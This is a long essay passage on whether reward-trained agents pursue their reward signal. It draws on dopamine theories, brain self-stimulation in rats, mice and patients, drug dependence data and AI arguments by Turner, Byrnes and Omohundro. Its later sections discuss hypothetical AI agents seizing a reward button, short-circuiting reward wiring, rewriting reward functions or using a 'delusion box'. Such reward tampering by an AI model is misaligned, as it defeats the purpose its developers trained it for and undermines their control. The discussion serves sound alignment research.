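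Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed instead a model called ANCCR, in which dopamine marks an event as important enough to look back for its cause. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed the theory, gave an example in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. Someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant looks back for a likely cause, settles on the restaurant and avoids it from then on.

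The animal learns how often a cue came before a reward, then converts this into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a tone comes before nine out of ten rewards, and tones are three times as common as rewards. The animal can work out that a tone leads to a reward about 30% of the time, without tracking what followed each tone.

According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all 11 of the team's experiments. In one, animals repeatedly received sugar they had no way to expect. Their dopamine response grew with repetition, whereas the classic model predicts that it will shrink.

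A neuroscientist who defends temporal-difference learning replied in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that Jeong and colleagues had tested only simple versions of it. The reply relies on an experiment in which the neuroscientist's group used virtual reality to teleport mice along a track toward a reward. The temporal-difference error depends on the change in value from one moment to the next, so a sudden jump toward the reward should produce a burst of dopamine and a jump away should produce a dip. Both happened, but ANCCR did not reproduce the pattern in the group's simulations. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine drops further when a reward with a 90% chance of arriving is withheld than when a reward with a 10% chance is.

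Namboodiri's main complaint is that the prediction-error theory has become too flexible to test. In some experiments, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal gets closer to a reward. Under the original theory, the ramp should disappear with learning, because an error late in the trial raises the value of earlier moments until there is no error left. Other researchers have adjusted the theory to produce ramps, but Namboodiri argues that each adjustment creates a new model and that no single version fits all the data. Joe Paton, who directs a neuroscience program in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group could explain most of the results from Namboodiri's experiments with prediction-error models. He thought the experiments might refute one version of the theory but fell far short of refuting the whole family of prediction-error models.

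Namboodiri's laboratory later taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water was coming (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*). Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials to learn this, while mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8. Total training time was about the same, so the first group apparently learned nothing extra from nine out of every ten trials. A standard temporal-difference learner learns a fixed amount from each trial, and none of the versions Burke and colleagues tried reproduced the result. ANCCR predicts it because it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives, and by an amount proportional to the time since the previous reward.

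The experiments also ruled out some simpler explanations. Mice that got only six trials a day, but a minute apart, still learned slowly. The pattern did not hold at the longest interval, where mice that waited an hour between trials needed 3.6 trials to learn and the formula predicted 1.3. Even so, these results are the best evidence so far against the usual versions of temporal-difference learning.

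Other laboratories have found dopamine responses that have little to do with reward. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry et al., 2022) showed that new but neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades as the stimuli become familiar. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang et al., 2022) studied what animals learn about a cue that comes just after a reward, and concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal and does not represent value. In songbirds practicing a song, dopamine tracks errors in their own singing.

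The debate was still unresolved in late 2026. Paton, who defends prediction-error models, had told The Transmitter that most researchers were not ready to abandon the theory, though he agreed that it needed refinement. That still seems reasonable, because ANCCR has trouble explaining some older findings, such as the drop in dopamine when an expected reward doesn't come. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on autism therapy, treats ANCCR as one of several viable alternatives.

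Each of these theories gives dopamine a role in learning, which is what A1 requires, and none implies that animals try to get dopamine, so the argument about AI doesn't depend heavily on which theory is right. If ANCCR is right, however, reward not only strengthens whatever the animal was just doing but also prompts the animal to work out what caused the reward. An agent would need to know what causes reward in order to seek it on purpose, though it could know this without wanting reward.

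### What counts as reward in a person?

Even a complete theory of dopamine would leave open whether people pursue the signal that trains them. A review by Montague, Hyman and Cohen conflated the training signal with the goal in a heading, "Reinforcement signals define an agent's goals." *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) presents the relationship between them as a puzzle, because reward has to be both simple enough for the brain to generate innately and something that people could ultimately be trying to achieve.

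The simplest view, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, is that a fixed set of innate triggers produces the reward signal. The usual examples are rich food, sex and injury, and money becomes valuable because it predicts some of them. The set may be larger. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, includes innate social drives and argues that a thought can set them off. For example, someone who realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward at that moment.

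De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism reduces science and love to means of triggering innate reward signals, and implies that the best possible life is one spent pressing a reward button. This is a serious problem for the view that people aim at the signals, but it doesn't affect the view that the signals only train people. On that second view, a child's enjoyment of his grandfather's stories can leave him with a lasting concern for his grandfather. Turner takes the same view of reward in AI. However, a nativist who adopts it has explained only how people learn, and still has to explain what they want.

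Juechems and Summerfield start from what people want. They point out that nature doesn't hand out points the way a video game does. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. They propose that people carry a set of target states and that reward is progress toward them:

reward = distance from the targets before − distance from the targets after

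An animal that is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food is a straight-line distance of 5 units from its target (√(16 + 9) = 5). One unit of water reduces the distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of food reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. The animal therefore drinks first, and water becomes less rewarding as its thirst fades. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to goals such as becoming a lawyer, where studying for an exam is rewarding because it brings the student closer to the goal.

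Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Activity in part of the frontal cortex followed how much each choice evened up the two species, and did not depend on the total number of animals. But participants' pay depended on how many animals they had of the scarcer species, so evening up the numbers also earned them money. The result therefore fits an ordinary reward theory fairly well too.

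The main difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. Evolution plausibly set the target for water, but not for becoming a lawyer. If people learn such goals because pursuing them is rewarding, the account is circular, since it defines reward as progress toward goals. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge the problem and say they don't know how people set their goals. Their definition also makes Turner's test hard to apply to people. If reward is progress toward a person's goals, nobody can choose the reward without the task unless they are fooled about their progress.

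In de Font-Reaulx's own view, the mind is trying to achieve "basic value", which it can't observe directly, and a reward signal is evidence of how much of it an action brought. Similarly, the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay with a similar view, gives the example of someone who tries escamoles, an ant-larva dish, for the first time, finds the taste rewarding, and concludes that escamoles are good. Other evidence can count too, so someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

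De Font-Reaulx argues from this that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead. A reward signal that the agent triggered itself would carry no information about basic value. An agent that knew this would discount the signal, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works, and would gain nothing by producing it. This reason not to wirehead would not apply to an agent that wanted the signal itself.

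For de Font-Reaulx, basic value is whatever quantity the mind's estimates are about, and it need not exist outside the mind. A person could spend a lifetime pursuing holiness even if nothing is holy. It is less clear that people treat their reward signals as evidence, since many drug users know exactly why the drug feels good and crave it anyway. On Berridge and Robinson's account, the craving comes from a system that keeps responding to the drug whatever the user believes about it. De Font-Reaulx can reply that the argument is only about rational agents, and that people can often resist such cravings when they reflect. But then evidentialism describes how people sometimes correct their wants better than it describes how they form them.

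The reassurance this account offers about AI is similarly limited. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can find the right values if the reward signal is right on average. If basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the learner never learns the right values. Standard reinforcement learning also uses the same number to train the agent and to define what it should maximize. Engineers who wanted an agent that treated reward as evidence would have to design it to separate these two roles, or hope that training happened to produce the separation.

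## What happens when animals or people can trigger the reward signal directly?

Wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward signal instead of doing what normally produces it, takes its name from experiments on rats with wires in their brains. Researchers have since given the equivalent of a reward button to mice and a small number of patients. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether a creature that learns from reward will pursue the signal once it can trigger it directly. Drugs provide cruder evidence, but from far more people.

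### Rats with electrodes

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that electrical stimulation of the brain can act as a reward. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022), Olds noticed that a rat kept going back to the place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. The researchers quickly built a device that let the rat turn on the current itself, and the rat worked hard to do so. They reported the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

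A rat that gets nothing for pressing a pedal will press it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour after that. When pressing delivered rewarding electrical stimulation to the brain, the rate in Olds's experiments rose to 200 an hour or more. Some rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

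The best-known claim about these rats is that they will starve for the stimulation. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats had only one hour a day to eat, and during that hour they could also press a lever for brain stimulation. Some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. This shows that rats can choose stimulation over food even when they badly need to eat. But because these rats had to do all their eating in that hour, the experiment doesn't show that a rat with food always available would starve.

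*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received up to six weeks of continuous stimulation in the medial forebrain bundle, a fiber tract where rats self-stimulate especially vigorously. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilized within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on. These rats received the stimulation without having to work for it and never had to choose between it and food, so the paper goes too far in claiming to refute the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. The result does suggest that the current doesn't destroy a rat's appetite, so the rats in the older experiments probably starved because pressing the lever took up the time they would have spent eating.

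It is also unclear which signal the electrodes triggered. Pallikaras and Shizgal explain that short electrical pulses mainly excite fast fibers that don't carry dopamine. For decades, the standard explanation was that these fibers pass the signal on to dopamine neurons. But a drug that prolongs dopamine's effects changed rats' behavior differently when they worked for electrical stimulation than when they worked for direct stimulation of dopamine neurons. Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore favor a model in which two separate pathways produce reward and converge later. If they are right, Olds's rats may have been pursuing something other than the dopamine signal that many neuroscientists think trains the brain.

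### Mice that switch on their own dopamine neurons

Newer experiments avoid that problem by using light. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) made dopamine neurons in mice sensitive to light and placed an optic fiber next to them. Pressing a lever turned on a laser, which made the neurons fire in bursts like those that natural rewards produce. Mice could earn up to 80 stimulations in a two-hour session, and trained mice earned all 80 within the first hour. They pressed much less after an injection of cocaine, which suggests that the drug and the laser act on the same circuits.

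After 12 days of training and three more baseline sessions, every third stimulation came with a mild foot shock. The team ran the same test on mice working for cocaine and on mice working for sugar water. A mouse counted as persisting if it earned at least 80% as many rewards as before.

| Reward | Mice tested | Persisted despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation of dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) |
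| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 |

The zero for sugar is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose a shock strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar, and these mice could eat as much as they wanted. The comparison with cocaine is more informative. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation may be more addictive than any drug, since cocaine also affects other brain chemicals that may make it less addictive.

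In other experiments, fewer than 68% of the mice persisted. The figure was 60% in a 2018 experiment by the same laboratory, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), and 42% (52 of 124) in a larger experiment published in 2026. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another laboratory's mice also split into a group that persisted and a group that gave up.

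These mice may not want the dopamine signal itself. Under premise A3, reward strengthens whatever the animal was doing, so a mouse might press the lever simply because dopamine strengthened its earlier presses. But when Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues changed the number of presses needed for a stimulation, the mice changed their rate of pressing to match (*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, 2013). They also didn't slow down as they do when they have had enough food. This looks more like pursuit of the stimulation than a fixed habit, although a simple learner could also adjust its pressing by trial and error.

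### Dopamine or food?

In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) let mice choose between a drop of tasty fat solution and an artificial reward, which was either stimulation of their dopamine neurons or an infusion of cocaine. This is close to Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. The table shows how the mice in each group chose.

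| Alternative to the fat | Mice | Preferred fat | No clear preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation (2 bursts) | 68 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Long stimulation (30 bursts), after experience of the short one | 27 | 22% | – | 78% |
| Long stimulation from the start | 27 | – | – | 100% |
| The same mice, with a risk of shock | 27 | 67% | – | 33% |
| Low dose of cocaine | 25 | 60% | 40% | – |
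| High dose of cocaine | 49 | 45% | – | 55% |

Most mice chose the dopamine signal over a drop of fat when the signal was strong enough, but usually not when it was weak. In one respect this was a harder test for the signal than Turner's, because the fat still brought its usual reward. But the mice weren't hungry, so they gave up only a treat, and the result doesn't show that they would abandon their pups for a burst of dopamine.

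The experiment also tested a popular theory of how drugs cause addiction. In the temporal-difference algorithm, a cue stops gaining value once the animal predicts the reward correctly. But drugs and laser stimulation raise dopamine directly, even when the animal fully expects them. If the brain treats that dopamine as a prediction error that never goes away, the cue's value should rise forever. With an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the value would rise by 0.1 on every trial and reach 50 after 500 trials.

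To check this, the team gave 29 mice more than 500 further trials over four weeks with the short stimulation and the fat. The short stimulation kept producing dopamine, as the theory requires, but the dopamine response to its cue did not grow. The mice did not shift toward the stimulation either, and those with no clear preference moved slightly toward the fat. This is good evidence that value does not grow without limit, at least for weak stimulation. Switching to the long stimulation did change many animals' preferences after a week of training.

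### Which mice persist?

Genes probably don't explain much of the difference between mice, because the laboratory's animals were almost genetically identical. In the 2015 experiment, the mice that persisted through the shocks also showed no stronger desire for stimulation at the start. They had pressed the lever about as often as the others before the shocks began, and they gave up at a similar point when the number of presses needed kept rising. But by the end of training, they pressed more often during the few seconds they waited for the laser, when pressing did nothing.

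The clearest brain difference was in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that is involved in decisions. In a 2015 study by Pascoli and colleagues, 14 of 16 mice kept pressing despite the shocks, but only 5 of the same 16 did when the researchers dampened activity in this region. In the 2018 work that Medical Xpress describes, strengthening a connection from this region to a deeper one caused compulsive pressing in a mouse that had stopped.

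Yang and colleagues found that a midbrain region that helps animals react to threats also contributes to persistence, separately from the contributor described above. The region responded less to shocks in the mice that persisted, and changing its activity could make those mice stop or make the others persist. So persistence may partly reflect a weak reaction to punishment rather than an unusually strong desire for the reward. That makes the share of mice that accept shocks an imperfect measure of how much they want dopamine.

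The 2026 experiment measured dopamine while mice learned. All the mice had a similar dopamine response to the stimulation itself, whatever they preferred. Their response to the cue for stimulation, compared with their response to the cue for fat, predicted their choices. Two mice could therefore receive the same signal and value it very differently.

Having an alternative also changed some mice's choices. Of the mice that kept seeking stimulation despite shocks when nothing else was available, 10 to 15% chose fat over stimulation with shocks when they could have either.

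### People with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* discusses a 1963 experiment in which his group placed electrodes in eight parts of a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to operate them. Heath later reported that stimulating an area near the front of the brain's midline caused some sexual arousal in 54 patients. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, the stimulation never produced an orgasm, and researchers disagree about whether it gave pleasure or only a craving for more.

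Two of Heath's patients show why it is hard to tell what people in these experiments wanted. One had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly, and wore a stimulator with several buttons for 17 weeks. *Physical Control of the Mind*, by the brain stimulation pioneer José Delgado, describes his case. The patient's favorite button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came, and he often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to press it. The other patient most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to recall a memory, but he never recalled it. Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients will stimulate themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

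Heath's patient B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. He was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and chronic suicidal depression, and Heath was using the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes the study as an infamous episode in gay conversion therapy. The study is a poor guide to what people in ordinary circumstances would do.

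*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986; details quoted by Mind Hacks) describes the most convincing human case. Doctors had implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm, and she often tampered with the device to strengthen the current. At times she begged others to limit her access, then demanded the device back soon after.

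Her tampering is hard to explain as a habit of turning a dial. She understood that the device caused the sensation and looked for new ways to get more of it, as we would expect of someone pursuing the signal or the feeling it gave her. Her pleas for help show that part of her also wanted to stop.

Other patients have been more restrained. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a man who was receiving deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. In this treatment, an implanted device sends a steady current into the brain. When his doctor tried higher settings, the man became euphoric, but he found the strongest effect overwhelming and accepted a lower setting. He later asked to be a little happier than that setting made him, and the doctor declined.

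Well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulation, and published cases of compulsive use are rare. This is limited reassurance, because surgeons usually target regions that control movement, most patients never feel euphoria from the device, and doctors limit how far patients can adjust it. Some patients still find a way to produce pleasure that nobody intended. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who learned to get a morphine-like feeling by switching his stimulator off and on. Only dozens of people have had access to pleasurable stimulation, and nearly all were seriously ill. Their cases show that a person can wirehead compulsively, but they can't be used to estimate how often people with such access would do so.

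### How many drug users become dependent?

Studies of drug use have much larger samples. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler (1994) used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate how many of the people who had tried each drug had ever become dependent on it.

| Drug | Users who had become dependent |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
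| Stimulants other than cocaine | 11% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

These figures leave out people who became dependent after the survey. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) instead estimated the lifetime risk of dependence among users, at 68% for nicotine, 23% for alcohol, 21% for cocaine and 9% for cannabis. Nicotine is the exception to the common claim that most users of any drug do not become dependent. Its high is mild compared with heroin's, so the intensity of the pleasure is a poor guide to how many of a drug's users become dependent.

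The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 292 million people worldwide used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2022, and that 64 million people, roughly one for every five users, had a drug use disorder. This ratio is close to the clinical estimate reported by Medical Xpress, that one person in five moves from controlled to compulsive use, but it measures something different. People with a disorder keep using for years, so they are more common among current users than among everyone who has ever tried a drug.

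People who try heroin are also unusual, so the 23% rate among them may not predict what would happen if everyone tried it. The Vietnam War came closer to that situation, because American soldiers could get very pure heroin easily and cheaply. The sociologist Lee Robins studied enlisted men who returned in September 1971. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth of all the men had become addicted. So more than 40% of those who tried these drugs became addicted, about twice the rate for heroin in the American survey.

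Only about 5% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again in their first ten months home, and 12% did so at some point in the first three years, often briefly. About half used heroin again after returning, so many avoided renewed addiction without abstaining completely. The men left a war zone and a supply of cheap heroin at the same time, so the study doesn't show how much each change mattered. Still, it is strong evidence that addiction need not be permanent.

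### What else is on offer?

The psychologist Bruce Alexander suspected that rats in drug experiments took drugs because they lived alone in bare cages. In the late 1970s, his group built Rat Park, a large enclosure where rats of both sexes could mix and play. They offered these rats, and rats isolated in ordinary cages, a choice between water and a sweetened morphine solution. The isolated rats drank much more of the morphine.

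The experiments were small, and the team measured drinking differently in the two settings. Bruce Petrie (1996) tried to repeat the result and found no reliable effect of housing. Suzanne Gage and Harry Sumnall reviewed the replication attempts in 2019 and found mixed results, though they thought other research supported the broader idea that surroundings affect drug use. Rat Park alone cannot support the popular claim that isolation, rather than the drug, causes addiction.

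In a more controlled test, Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) gave rats that had learned to self-administer methamphetamine or heroin a choice between two levers. One delivered the drug, and the other opened a door so the rat could spend a minute with a companion. The rats nearly always chose the companion, even if they met criteria for addiction. When the researchers delayed the companion's arrival or punished the rats for choosing company, many went back to the drug.

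Venniro's rats seem to have chosen differently from Pascoli's mice, just over half of which preferred a high dose of cocaine to fat. The difference could come from the species, the drug or the procedure, but a rat may also value a companion more than a well-fed mouse values a drop of fat. In both experiments, the animals compared the drug with what else they could get and considered what they had to do or endure to get it, and few chose the drug regardless of both.

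In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) offers a different way to tell capture from ordinary preference. He argues that addictions work through the same reward process as any other choice and differ only in that the preference is temporary. The addict wants the drug when it is near and wants to be rid of it at other times. Portenoy's patient fits this well, as she repeatedly gave up the stimulator and then demanded it back. Someone who calmly preferred the stimulator all their life would not be an addict by this standard, but would be a much clearer example of a reward-seeking agent.

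### Capture after first contact

Those who doubt that AI will seek reward can point out that most drug users never become dependent, that most of the addicted soldiers Robins studied recovered, and that Venniro's rats preferred company to drugs. All of them had felt the reward directly and still cared about other things. Those who expect AI to seek reward can reply that this restraint comes from weak signals and good alternatives. When the signal was strong and carried no punishment, 78 to 100% of Pascoli's mice preferred it to food.

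Steven Byrnes, whose account of innate rewards came up earlier, has a view that fits both sets of facts. He thinks agents tend to keep wireheading once they have started, but don't naturally seek it out beforehand. An agent judges a plan with its current value function. Trying wireheading changes that function, and only then does the agent want to do it again.

His example is an agent that gets reward when someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and may try to seize control of it. A wire behind the wall carries the signal, and short-circuiting the wire would also produce reward. Suppose the agent values pressing the button at 1 and short-circuiting the wire at 0, because it has never short-circuited the wire. It therefore chooses the button, even if it understands the wiring perfectly. If it short-circuits the wire once and gets a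 reward of 20, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value of short-circuiting to 2, and from then on the agent prefers that to pressing the button.

One critic replied to Byrnes that this kind of safety is fragile, because a slightly smarter agent would notice the wire behind the button and then its own reward circuit. The critic argued that people avoid this only because evolution made them care about the real world. Byrnes answered that he understands how addictive drugs work and doesn't want to take them, which shows that, at least in a person, knowledge alone doesn't have to create the desire.

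In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2013) discusses a proof by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that reinforcement learning agents will choose to use a "delusion box", which lets them inflate the reward they observe. Hibbard calls this a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats. The analogy fits well in that both the rat and the agent can raise their reward without achieving anything else, but it fits less well for how they come to do so. Ring and Orseau's agents choose actions by predicting how much reward they will observe, so they use the box as soon as they can foresee what it does, whereas Olds's rat had to feel the current first.

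The evidence on animals and people supports Byrnes's claim that contact creates a desire that wasn't there before, but not the stronger claim that one contact is enough to make an agent pursue the reward permanently. Most people who try cocaine don't become dependent on it, and extra training with weak stimulation didn't get Pascoli's mice to choose it over fat. In the example with the wire, one try was enough only because the reward was twenty times as large as the button's.

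Policy gradient methods share the feature that Byrnes relies on, since they can strengthen only actions the network has taken. A network that never tampers with its reward during training gets no direct reinforcement for tampering. But training usually involves a lot of trial and error, and a network that tampers by chance may do it again for the same reason that Olds's rat went back to the lever.

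## Why do most people avoid rewards they know they could get?

Most people have heard that cocaine feels very good, and many could get some if they tried, but most never take it. Unlike a network that has never come across a reward, these people know about the reward and turn it down. Turner and Byrnes both explain this by foresight. In their view, people who care about other things avoid the drug because they expect it to change what they care about.

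### Avoiding cigarettes

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided smoking because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions and getting into new situations. It is incomplete when the learner has never been in some of the situations it could reach, and deliberately so when the learner avoids them to keep its desires from changing in a way it doesn't want.

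Suppose someone offers heroin to a mother who is devoted to her children. She predicts that it would feel wonderful, but also that the feeling would make her want more heroin, so badly that she would neglect her children. She judges this future by what she cares about today, so she refuses. Because she never takes the heroin, it never reinforces anything, and she goes on caring about her children.

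A single accidental short circuit could get Byrnes's agent hooked on the red button. The mother is safer because she has a reason to prevent such accidents.

Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who has learned to care about dogs, for example, has a reason not to become someone who cares only about stimulation. Turner expected the same of a capable trash robot, which would foresee that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button and leave the trash on the floor. Premise A3 explains how people come to care about things in the world, and foresight would explain how they keep caring once they learn that stronger rewards exist.

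Omohundro (2009) had already argued, in *AGI-08 Talk*, that capable AIs will almost always protect their goals, since an agent that loved books would fail by its own standards if it became one that burned them. But Omohundro also described a chess robot that counts its wins. The robot has no reason to tamper with the count if it wants to win games, but if it wants a high count, it will simply raise it, which Omohundro compared to a rat pressing a lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. So protecting its goals leads an agent to avoid reward only if it already wants something else.

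### Why learning theory doesn't send everyone after cocaine

Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learning algorithm converges on the policy that collects the most reward. Turner argued that if these theorems applied to people, their learning algorithm would force them to become drug addicts.

One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly updates each value from the situations next to it:

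V(now) = the highest r + γV(next) that any action offers

A large reward anywhere therefore raises the value of the situations leading to it, then of the situations leading to those, and so on. Suppose ordinary life brings a reward of 1 a day forever and γ is 0.99, so staying home is worth 100. Cocaine is available 100 days' travel away and gives a single reward of 1,000. From home, the trip is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, even if the traveler gets no other reward during the trip or afterward, so the best policy is to go.

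Value iteration can work this out because it starts with a complete description of the world and its rewards. A learner without that description has to try every action in every situation many times before the usual guarantees apply. Those actions would include taking cocaine and, as Byrnes points out, dropping an anvil on one's own head. No person explores like that, and Turner argues that no AI acting in the real world will either.

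This defeats the simple argument that a trained agent must end up pursuing the largest reward available because reinforcement learning finds the best policy. Agents may still find large rewards, but nothing guarantees that they will. This objection is weaker for an AI that trains in a simulation, where it can restart after a fatal mistake.

### Raspberries and blueberries

Turner gave critics of the essay a simple numerical example. An agent has learned to pick raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and pick fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze.

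Let p be the probability that the agent goes for the blueberry, and suppose one parameter, θ, controls it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is 100p + 1(1 − p). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the expected push toward the blueberry is:

expected push = p(1 − p)(100 − 1)

The push contains the factor p because the agent can learn from the blueberry only by taking it. The last column of the table shows the effect of one blueberry under the simplest policy gradient rule with a step size of 0.1.

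| Chance of taking the blueberry | Expected push | Average number of tries to the first blueberry | Chance after one blueberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.98 | 100 | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 1 million | 2.2% |
| Zero | 0 | Never happens | – |

The calculation supports Turner, since an agent that never takes the blueberry gets no push toward it, however large the reward. But the averages don't show how suddenly the agent can change. At 1 in 100, it typically goes dozens of tries with almost no change, and then a single blueberry makes it a near-certain blueberry seeker. A policy of this form also never reaches a probability of exactly zero. Even at 1 in a million, the chance of taking at least one blueberry over a million tries is about 63%.

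Whether someone avoids a reward depends on how often it is offered as well as on their willpower. Someone who is offered cocaine at ten parties and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of accepting each time has about a 1% chance of ever trying it. An AI with the same chance of giving in each time would almost certainly give in at least once during a long training run that kept offering the reward.

### Would a planner just take the blueberry?

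One critic found Turner's agent implausible. The critic argued that if the agent can predict how a reward would change it, it can surely predict the reward too, and any sensible planner would then go for the blueberry. The critic's example was EfficientZero, a program that learns to play video games by planning with a learned model of the game, but the critic only predicted what the program would do and did not report a test.

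Whether the critic is right depends on how the agent scores its plans. Suppose it expects ten more chances to pick fruit, and knows that one blueberry would make it pick blueberries from then on. If it scores plans by predicted reward, it picks the blueberry, because ten blueberries score 1,000 and ten raspberries score 10. If it makes the same predictions but scores plans by the number of raspberries, it sticks with raspberries, because that plan scores 10 and trying the blueberry scores 0.

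*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a robot that gains a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. If the robot is designed to maximize the reward it will observe, it may have reason to rewrite its reward function so that rocks earn points. A robot that judges the future by its current reward function has no such reason, because that function still penalizes rocks.

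The critic also argued that EfficientZero improves by finding plans it predicts will earn more reward than its old ones. Each such plan is a kind of blueberry, and if the program avoided them to protect its existing habits, it could never learn to play well. This is a strong objection to any claim that planners in general will avoid higher rewards, but it doesn't apply to an agent that plans by what it already cares about. Turner replied that the case was meant only to show that such avoidance is possible, and didn't know how often it would happen.

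People plan partly by what they care about and partly by how good they expect things to feel. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests why learning about the reward system may not make people want its signals. A child discovers that candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals come with the same reward. Candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the signals attractive. The rats didn't learn about the added sound for the same reason. Byrnes still expects people to have a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward when other things are equal.

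The critic agreed that people often avoid drugs on purpose but thought they did so mainly to protect their ability to shape their own futures. That would also explain why people refuse heroin, since addiction would leave them with fewer options. On this view, an AI would show the same restraint only if it also wanted to keep its options open.

### The reasons people give

Some people refuse drugs for the reason Byrnes gives. *Reorienting risk to resilience* asked street-involved young people why they didn't inject drugs. One mentioned having an "extremely addictive personality" and expected to "like it and continue to do it." Turner's raspberry picker reasons almost exactly this way, but this young person wasn't defending a theory of reinforcement learning.

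Most of the reasons in these interviews are more ordinary. Other young people in the same study were afraid of needles. In *Careers in ecstasy use*, people who had never taken ecstasy gave five main reasons: its immediate effects, damage to their health, fear of addiction, moral principle, and not needing it to have fun. Some of those who feared addiction had watched friends stop going to parties without ecstasy. The students in *How to prevent alcohol and illicit drug use among students* mentioned their parents, sports ambitions and staying in control, and some just weren't interested.

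Some people do avoid drugs because they foresee that drugs would change what they want, but this is probably a minor part of why most people avoid them. Someone who fears an overdose or an angry parent is weighing ordinary risks, as even a pure reward-seeker would. Someone with no interest in drugs isn't abstaining to protect their current desires. We can't determine how large a part foresight plays from these studies, because they were small and relied on interviews, and people may not know their own reasons.

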